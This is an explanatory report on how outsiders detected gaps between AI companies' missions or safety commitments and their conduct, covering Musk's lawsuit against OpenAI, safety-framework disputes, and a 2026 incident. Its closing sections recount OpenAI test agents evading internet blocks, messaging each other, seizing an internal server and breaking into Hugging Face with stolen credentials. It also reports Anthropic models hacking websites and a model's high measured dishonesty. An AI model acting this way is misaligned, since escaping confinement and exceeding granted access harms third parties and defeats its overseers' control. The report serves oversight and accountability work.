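Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026), Musk and other entrepreneurs pledged $1 billion to develop AI for humanity's benefit, free of commercial pressure. In its tax form for 2016, OpenAI described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That phrase is narrower than the full mission and easier to compare with OpenAI's conduct.

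By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk wanted control, but the others refused. He left the board in 2018.

OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit, which still governed the whole organization. At that multiple, the cap on Microsoft's first investment would be $100 billion. A cap that high might never have taken effect, though Musk later gave it as his reason for not objecting.

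Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to OpenAI's language model in 2020 and agreed to invest another $10 billion in 2023. That November the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candor. Microsoft and the employees objected, and within five days he was back and a new board was taking over. Murray and Andhov think this showed that commercial interests had prevailed over the board meant to protect the mission. Outsiders could at least see that the nonprofit's control was weaker than it looked on paper.

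In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company without profit caps. OpenAI first planned to make the business independent of the nonprofit. In May 2025 it dropped that plan and proposed that the nonprofit would control a public benefit corporation, as Nolan (2025) reported in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*.

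The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for almost a year before it completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* describes the terms. The foundation appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. A foundation committee can halt the release of a product it considers too risky. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, doubts that the directors can oversee themselves, since all but one sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company.

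### When Musk should have known

A statute of limitations sets how long a person has to sue. According to Finet, in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, his main claim, and two for unjust enrichment. The main claim was that OpenAI's leaders had taken money he gave for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. The other was that Altman and Brockman had unfairly profited at his expense.

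The time limit starts to run when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, of the harm. Because "should have known" is enough, plaintiffs can't extend the deadline by ignoring evidence. A court must therefore determine when the available evidence would have alerted a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position. A historian dating the end of a recognition lag has a similar task, but asks about the public rather than one person.

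Musk first sued in a state court in February 2024, then dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court on August 5. *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026) lists the cutoffs counted back from the federal filing date as August 5, 2021, for the charitable trust claim and August 5, 2022, for unjust enrichment. The cutoff for a third claim, that Microsoft had aided the breach, was November 14, 2021.

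OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known for years. In 2017 he had discussed a for-profit arm with the other founders and proposed merging OpenAI with Tesla, his car company. The for-profit arm and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment were public in 2019. In 2020 he posted that Microsoft's exclusive license seemed to be "the opposite of open". His direct donations had stopped in 2017, so in OpenAI's view nothing that happened later could have restarted the time limit for suing.

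Musk had an answer for each date. He testified that the 2019 for-profit arm was compatible with a nonprofit because it capped investors' returns, and that Altman assured him after his 2020 post that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He said he understood what had happened only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment, because he reasoned that nobody would invest that much without expecting a large return. His lawyers added that the breach was not complete until the 2023 deal, which they said removed the caps. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

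OpenAI twice asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss Musk's claims as filed too late. She refused both times because the two sides disagreed about the facts, and left the question to a jury. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. In closing, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates" (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026).

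The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18, 2026, and the judge had their verdict by 10:23. They found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she immediately adopted its finding, saying a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims.

The jurors had to find only that Musk should have known before the cutoffs, not exactly when. For the charitable trust claim, that means no more than 31 months after OpenAI created the for-profit arm. Investors in Merck had won a similar argument in 2010 because they needed to discover the company's state of mind, which was still hidden when the heart data became public. Musk's complaint, however, was mainly about OpenAI's structure, which anyone could look up.

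This test is hard on a plaintiff when a company changes in small public steps. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have pointed to the cap on profits and the nonprofit's control. By 2024, it could say that everyone had known about the for-profit arm for five years. Still, deadlines protect people who have relied on the existing arrangement, and by 2024 investors had committed billions of dollars to the structure Musk wanted to undo. Musk is also a poor example of someone who missed a gradual change, given his 2020 post.

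### What the verdict left undecided

The jury answered only the questions about timing. It did not decide whether Musk's $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust. OpenAI said the money came without conditions and that nobody had promised to keep the organization a nonprofit forever. The jury also did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

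Both sides described the verdict inaccurately. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it was substantive and that the facts showed a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, only "WHEN they did it", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The jury made no finding about OpenAI's mission or about whether the two men had stolen a charity. Musk had dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

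Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The trial had dealt with only three of his dozens of claims, so Molo planned to ask permission to appeal before the court resolved the rest. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because when Musk knew is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. As of early December 2026, no appeals court ruling was publicly known.

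The lawsuit failed, but it brought out evidence that outsiders could not have found in public records. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private journal that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to the nonprofit form if it was going to become a benefit corporation a few months later. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that the judge cited this entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. In another entry, Brockman called it "morally bankrupt" to set up a for-profit company without Musk.

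These entries became public more than eight years after they were written. They show that one founder saw a conflict between what OpenAI was saying and what it was considering, but they were written during a negotiation and don't establish that anyone had decided to change the structure. Altman and Brockman told the jury that the real dispute in those months was over Musk's demand for control.

### Whether Musk counts as an outsider

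Musk was an insider until he left the board in 2018. After that he had no routine access to OpenAI's internal information, but he was unusually well informed for an outsider because he knew about the 2017 discussions and could ask Altman for an explanation. The jury's finding is therefore weak evidence of when an ordinary donor should have become suspicious. Such a donor could have read about the for-profit arm in 2019 but had no way to learn that the founders had been arguing over one in 2017.

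Musk was also a competitor through xAI, and in 2025 he led an investor group that tried to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97 billion. OpenAI called his lawsuit an attempt to slow down a rival. Wirecard's short sellers also stood to gain from their accusations, which turned out to be largely right, so Musk's motive is a reason to check his evidence rather than dismiss it.

Few other people could have sued. In the usual legal view, state authorities, not donors, enforce a charity's purposes. The verdict did not settle whether a donor to an AI nonprofit can sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's case and negotiated with OpenAI instead. Bonta said the resulting agreement would ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose".

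A coalition of California nonprofits had wanted Bonta to go much further and make OpenAI transfer all its assets to an independent nonprofit. Ebrahim points to a precedent from 1992, when the California health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company. Regulators required it to give 80% of its equity to a separate health foundation, which gave the foundation majority control. OpenAI's foundation received a stake about a third as large, although it kept the power to appoint the board.

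Since October 2025, stockholders have had a limited right to sue as well. Delaware law requires those suing to own at least 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). If OpenAI lists its shares on a stock exchange, as it has been preparing to do, $2 million worth will be enough. A listing would let many more outsiders challenge the company in court, but it would also add to the pressure for profit.

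In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, two watchdog groups that could not sue OpenAI, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long compilation of concerns about the company's governance, leadership and culture. It drew on legal complaints, press reports, open letters and social media posts, and Nolan noted that much of the material had already appeared elsewhere. Putting scattered evidence in one place can shorten a recognition lag, but not a detection lag. There is little sign that the compilation changed the restructuring, since OpenAI had replaced its original plan the month before. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

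### The word "safely"

American charities briefly describe their mission on a yearly tax form. Anyone can read the description, and the government can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. For *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 from a public database. He used an AI coding tool to arrange them like successive versions of a computer program, so that every edit was visible.

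| Tax form for | OpenAI's description of its mission |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | To advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, help the world build safe AI and share its plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | The part about sharing plans openly is gone |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | To build "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself |
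| 2022–2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety |

The form for 2024 became public in November 2025. Ebrahim noticed while reading it that "safely" had disappeared, and wrote about the change in February 2026. Willison published his comparison on February 13. Ten days later Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, credited Ebrahim with noticing first, although Ebrahim himself had written that a few highly specialized outlets had already covered it. Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added "safely" only in the form for 2022, but Gioino wrote that the word had been in every earlier filing. The versions before 2022 all mentioned safe AI in some way.

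Ebrahim reads the deletion as a signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. He also thinks it will be harder to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it. OpenAI says its purpose has not changed. When it announced the restructuring, it said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and that it planned to pursue that goal mainly by trying to build safe AI. Its website still describes safety as part of the mission. OpenAI also defends the structure by arguing that it could not have competed with Google DeepMind without investors' money.

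That OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission on a tax form is weak evidence about how it treats safety. Its agreement with the attorneys general contains specific safety terms, which bind the company more tightly than a sentence on a tax form. In June 2025, months before the form came out, Nolan already described OpenAI's founding mission as ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity, without the word "safely". A better test would be whether the foundation's safety committee ever stops a release.

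OpenAI's form for 2024 also dropped a phrase that matters more to the dispute over the nonprofit. In every form from 2016 to 2023, OpenAI had described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", although for the last five of those years it had a for-profit arm with investors who expected a return. OpenAI could reply that the nonprofit itself had no such need and that the caps on investors' returns protected it. But the phrase fitted the organization less well each year. Removing it brought OpenAI's words into line with its conduct, so a reader who saw only the latest form would find no gap between them.

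### Dating the two changes

The onset date for the change of structure is disputed. The table uses 2019, when OpenAI first took money from investors who expected a return. If OpenAI is right that it never promised to remain a nonprofit, there was no gap to detect. Musk claims the breach became complete only with the 2023 investment, and dating onset from then would reduce the recognition lag to about a year or less.

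The date when OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission is uncertain because OpenAI didn't file its tax form for 2024 until late 2025. If it had changed the mission in January 2024, outsiders would have had to wait 22 months to read about it in the form. The term "public recognition" also fits this case only loosely, because the reply that Gioino quoted was an earlier OpenAI statement about the restructuring.

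| OpenAI | For-profit structure (disputed) | Removal of "safely" |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 2019: OpenAI creates the capped-profit arm | Between January 2024 and the filing in late 2025 |
| Insider knowledge | 2017: the founders discuss a for-profit arm | By the date of filing |
| First outside signal | 2019: the new arm and Microsoft's investment are public | November 2025: the tax form becomes public |
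| Public recognition | February 2024 at the latest: Musk's first lawsuit | February 2026: articles by Ebrahim, Willison and Gioino |
| Confirmation | None: the court did not decide whether OpenAI broke a promise | November 2025: the form itself establishes the new wording |
| Detection lag | None | From a few weeks at most to 22 months |
| Recognition lag | 4 to 5 years | About 3 months |
| Channel | The company's own disclosures, then a founder's lawsuit | A public filing, then an academic and a blogger who compared it with older ones |

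## Published safety frameworks checked by outside watchdogs

Few people read a charity's tax forms, and articles on OpenAI's missing word took about three months to appear. AI companies' safety frameworks have more regular readers. The Midas Project, one of the groups behind *The OpenAI Files*, runs a site called Watchtower that tracks changes to these policies and violations of them. Zach Stein-Perlman runs another watchdog, AI Lab Watch. Since neither has inside access to the companies, they compare the frameworks with model cards or system cards, the reports developers publish on new models' test results and safeguards.

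The idea of such frameworks dates from 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have since published one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would follow their frameworks. In the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher recounts this promise and describes four alleged failures to keep it.

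### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman wrote that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company must do at each level of danger. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. To put such a model into "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI must have safeguards "against misalignment" that meet its High standard. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. If it were also good at hacking and OpenAI's staff used it widely, it might disable the systems meant to contain it.

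OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes at length how the company stops customers from misusing the model, but covers misalignment much more briefly. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal report on the safety of internal use. According to a note in the same section, the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and OpenAI had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

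Within five days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Its spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

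The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column of the framework's table that describes the risk, but the column that lists OpenAI's duties has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Stein-Perlman had been less sure in an April 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He concluded that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but called the result confusing because other passages suggested that autonomy might be the real trigger. So OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity after the fact, but The Midas Project's reading is still more natural, and OpenAI had ten months to fix the wording before it mattered.

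OpenAI's reading also has a practical weakness. The company admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but did not apply the same caution to autonomy. OpenAI later said it was monitoring all agentic uses of its Astra model, including during training and testing, and could interrupt high-risk activity.

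### xAI's Grok Code Fast 1

The dispute over xAI involves its *Risk Management Framework* (August 20, 2025), which set a condition for releasing a model: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it.

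Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model but did not mention the limit. xAI wrote that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model had less knowledge of subjects such as biology and hacking than Grok 4, xAI's general-purpose model.

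The framework has no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledges in the model card that people could use this one for general chat. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, since it acts on a computer as well as answering questions. It would be odd for xAI to call a number the "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" and then treat it as optional, though the company might have pointed out that its framework describes thresholds it "may utilize" and doesn't promise to apply them.

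Stein-Perlman added a comparison of the two figures to a post criticizing the framework. The Information reported the violation about five weeks after the release and credited AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman told The Information that xAI was trying to break its policy quietly. The accusation is only partly fair, because xAI published the score itself. xAI is not known to have responded.

This was the easiest of the four commitments to check, but it may not have been worth much. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment" and that a model could pass while lying almost half the time. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. She calls this an honesty rate but evidently means dishonesty, since she says it fell just below the limit. On December 31, 2025, xAI published a replacement,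 the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with the California law.

### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

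The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google DeepMind had published those in November in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the model was safe to launch.

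Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19 (Constellation Research, *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026). The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the model for a week before its announcement. Swagath's trade report *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (2026) supports this inference, describing the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. But Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so Google's first answer may have been loosely true.

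The model card reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. It found that the model had not reached any of the framework's critical levels, although its hacking ability had passed an early warning threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro's had. On a test of AI research skills, the model averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, up from 1.04.

In its framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises an evaluation when performance rises materially, regardless of the underlying model. The model card gives no dates for the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Google ran them before February 12. If it did, it kept that promise and published the results a week late. If it ran them afterward, customers had a much stronger system before Google had checked it. This uncertainty makes the case against Google weaker than the one against xAI.

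Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google said it had tested the model before release and would publish a card, but it still had not done so a week later. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card.

### Anthropic's new scaling policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. When the company revised the policy in October 2024, it reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" (*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*).

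Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are explicitly not "hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic's models at the time did not yet require such a review.

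Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies, led the rewrite. He had pushed for the change for about a year and gave his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). The old policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought its models might well reach the level requiring this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defenses in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

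He did not think a pause by Anthropic alone would reduce the danger, because competitors would continue. A pause might have been worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but he doubted that the evidence would be clear enough. In May 2025, Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that paused because of such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

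Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have such serious consequences. He did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, notes that such an incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk.

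This argument matters to outsiders because they rely on what companies write about their own models. A strict promise is easier to check, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to understate a model's capabilities. Version 3.0 weakens that incentive but leaves watchdogs fewer firm promises to check.

### Whether rewriting a promise is a gap

The watchdogs had nothing to uncover at Anthropic because the company announced and explained the change. Its conduct did not contradict the new text. The old promise applied only if a model became dangerous enough and lacked adequate safeguards, and Anthropic said it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels. If that is right, Anthropic did not break the promise before withdrawing it.

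Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He said the popular view was that the policy was binding, like being tied to a mast, and admitted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. One reader commented under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had described the policy in almost every conversation as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the revision as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

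Anthropic's change is better described as openly withdrawing a promise that many people had thought was permanent than as secretly departing from its word. The public text included a warning that anyone could have read, and outsiders learned of the withdrawal on the day it happened. It can still be a serious loss. The small print doesn't settle the matter, because people took jobs and formed opinions based on what employees told them.

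Anthropic makes it easier than most companies do to compare versions of its safety framework. It keeps earlier versions on its website, along with marked-up copies that show the edits. The framework had reached version 3.3 by May 26, 2026.

The change had limited legal effect. Shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but does not bind the company to particular safeguards at each level. The scaling policy contained the detailed promises but had no legal force. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the framework because the company had designed it to be easy to follow.

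There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because companies would make fewer ambitious promises if they were legally liable for all of them. But readers then need to know which document a promise is in. A watchdog that found Anthropic breaking its scaling policy could embarrass the company but might have no violation to report to the state.

### The dates compared

OpenAI's case is hard to date because the disputed safeguards were for use of GPT-5.3-Codex inside the company, which may have begun before the public release. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI's staff first used the model on a large scale, so the true detection lag could be weeks or months. The table also counts one news outlet's report as public recognition, which is a generous reading of the term.

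| | GPT-5.3-Codex (disputed) | Grok Code Fast 1 | Deep Think (disputed) | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | By February 5, 2026 | August 2025: release above the limit | February 12, 2026 | February 24, 2026, if a rewrite counts |
| Insider knowledge | By February 5, 2026 | By August 26, 2025 | By February 12, 2026 | About early 2025: Karnofsky begins pushing for the change |
| First outside signal | February 5, 2026: system card | August 26, 2025: model card | February 12, 2026: puzzle score | February 24, 2026: announcement |
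| Public recognition | February 10, 2026: Fortune's report and OpenAI's reply | About October 1, 2025: The Information's report | None known outside the Midas Project | February 2026 |
| Confirmation | None | August 26, 2025: xAI's own figure | None | February 24, 2026: announcement |
| Detection lag | None from release; unknown from internal use | None | None | None |
| Recognition lag | 5 days | About 5 weeks | Unknown | Almost none |
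| Channel | Watchdog comparing two documents | Watchdog comparing two documents | Watchdog questioning the company | The company's announcement |

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Other outsiders check many promises at once. On the 30 yes-or-no indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the White House commitments, the 16 companies averaged 53%, judging by what each had published by December 31, 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. (A passage in their results gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.)

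A zero on any indicator means that public evidence was lacking, not that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports so that each company would control its own score. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time before discussing the rest, which suggests that the wording left room for interpretation.

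High scores also need careful reading, because the scores measure disclosure much better than conduct. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and passed automatically. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI ranked first at the end of the year in which journalists exposed its exit agreements and reported that its safety team had not received the promised computing power.

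The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The institute credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to misalignment and internal use, but urged it to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". The institute also said it was unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

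### False documents and enforcement

All the decisive evidence in these cases came from the companies themselves. AI Lab Watch could catch xAI because xAI published the 71.9% score. If xAI had left the score out, outsiders would not have seen the contradiction, and if it had reported 49%, the model would have appeared to comply. Readers of the VIGOR paper on Vioxx likewise could not have discovered the three missing heart attacks without another source of data.

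Watchdogs are also limited to exposing companies that disclose enough to contradict themselves. Much of the Midas Project's case rested on OpenAI's admission that its monitoring was inadequate. A developer that wrote a vaguer system card would be harder to accuse, so public criticism may lead companies to disclose less. Even OpenAI's card is a public summary of a longer internal report on its safeguards against hacking, and it omits details that might help attackers.

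Outside testers can supply evidence that doesn't come from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex and found a way around them that worked across many forbidden requests. But the public account of this test appears in OpenAI's system card, so readers depend on the company to report it accurately unless the testers also publish their results.

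None of the four cases is known to have led to an investigation or a penalty. xAI released its model four months before California's law took effect. When Nolan asked about OpenAI in February 2026, the state attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. According to Gallagher, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation; OpenAI was then valued at $730 billion.

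## Two discoveries of 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion and METR's review of Anthropic

The watchdogs who accused xAI and OpenAI worked from what those companies had published, but two discoveries in 2026 relied on unpublished evidence. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that someone had broken into its systems. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. In November, the evaluator METR reported what Anthropic's private files showed about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

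### Who noticed the intrusion

OpenAI was testing its models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full hacking ability. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got online on July 8, looked for material that would help them pass the test, and by July 13 had broken into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service.

On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside its own network, which staff did not yet connect with Hugging Face. On July 20 staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name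 of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its agents' role on July 21. It published this chronology in a technical report on August 26.

The intrusion has several possible starting dates, depending on which step one counts. The agents reached the internet on July 8, began storing material in a stranger's account at another company on July 9, collected Hugging Face users' credentials on July 10 and got into Hugging Face's own systems on July 11. There are also two possible discovery dates. OpenAI noticed its agents misbehaving on its own systems on July 19 and linked them to the attack on July 20.

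Outsiders therefore had evidence of the attack four days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, whereas insiders usually know first. Hugging Face found out first because it was the victim, and it would have seen nothing if the agents had misbehaved only inside OpenAI. Its investigators might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI on their own, though OpenAI did not say when they found the server's name.

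No law required OpenAI to tell the public, but it did so within about a day of making the connection, which was fast compared with Merck or Wells Fargo. Hugging Face also knew by then, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the matter quiet.

### The warnings since May

The August report also revealed that OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
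|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent tries to get around the block on internet access and fails | Nobody known at the time |
| May 26 | Other agents succeed | Around this date, an internal team sees forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with others |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
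| July 5 | Another alert follows an outage | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server and shut it down |
| July 7 | The hacking tests resume | |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody known at the time |

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the server software's maker. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, although a team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

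OpenAI had been partly candid in public about its safeguards. It had admitted in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that its internal monitoring did not work in real time. Outsiders therefore knew of one weakness in general terms, but not that agents had been getting past OpenAI's controls since May.

It is unclear whether these tests fell under the Preparedness Framework's rule on large-scale internal use, which was at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and only a small number of staff used it. OpenAI could argue that this was not large-scale deployment, even though those few staff ran many agents. OpenAI also wrote that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe, which may be true, but those guardrails were not in place during the tests.

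The intrusion is better described as an incident than as a gap between mission and conduct, because OpenAI did not intend it and is not known to have promised that a model under test could never escape. The conduct that might count as a gap came in the weeks before. By publishing a safety framework, OpenAI gave outsiders reason to expect that its staff would stop a test when agents broke the rules of their confinement, but on June 27 the staff let the test continue. They seem to have misjudged a warning rather than hidden one, and few companies would announce every failure of an internal test. Still, legislators and customers who relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its safeguards had incomplete information until late July.

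Most of these dates come from OpenAI alone. But it let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigate the agents' behavior, and METR has published an account. The two groups also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to a notice attached to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to July 21. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected production, but METR had not verified the fixes.

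Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that during one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to go back through its records.

### What Anthropic said in August

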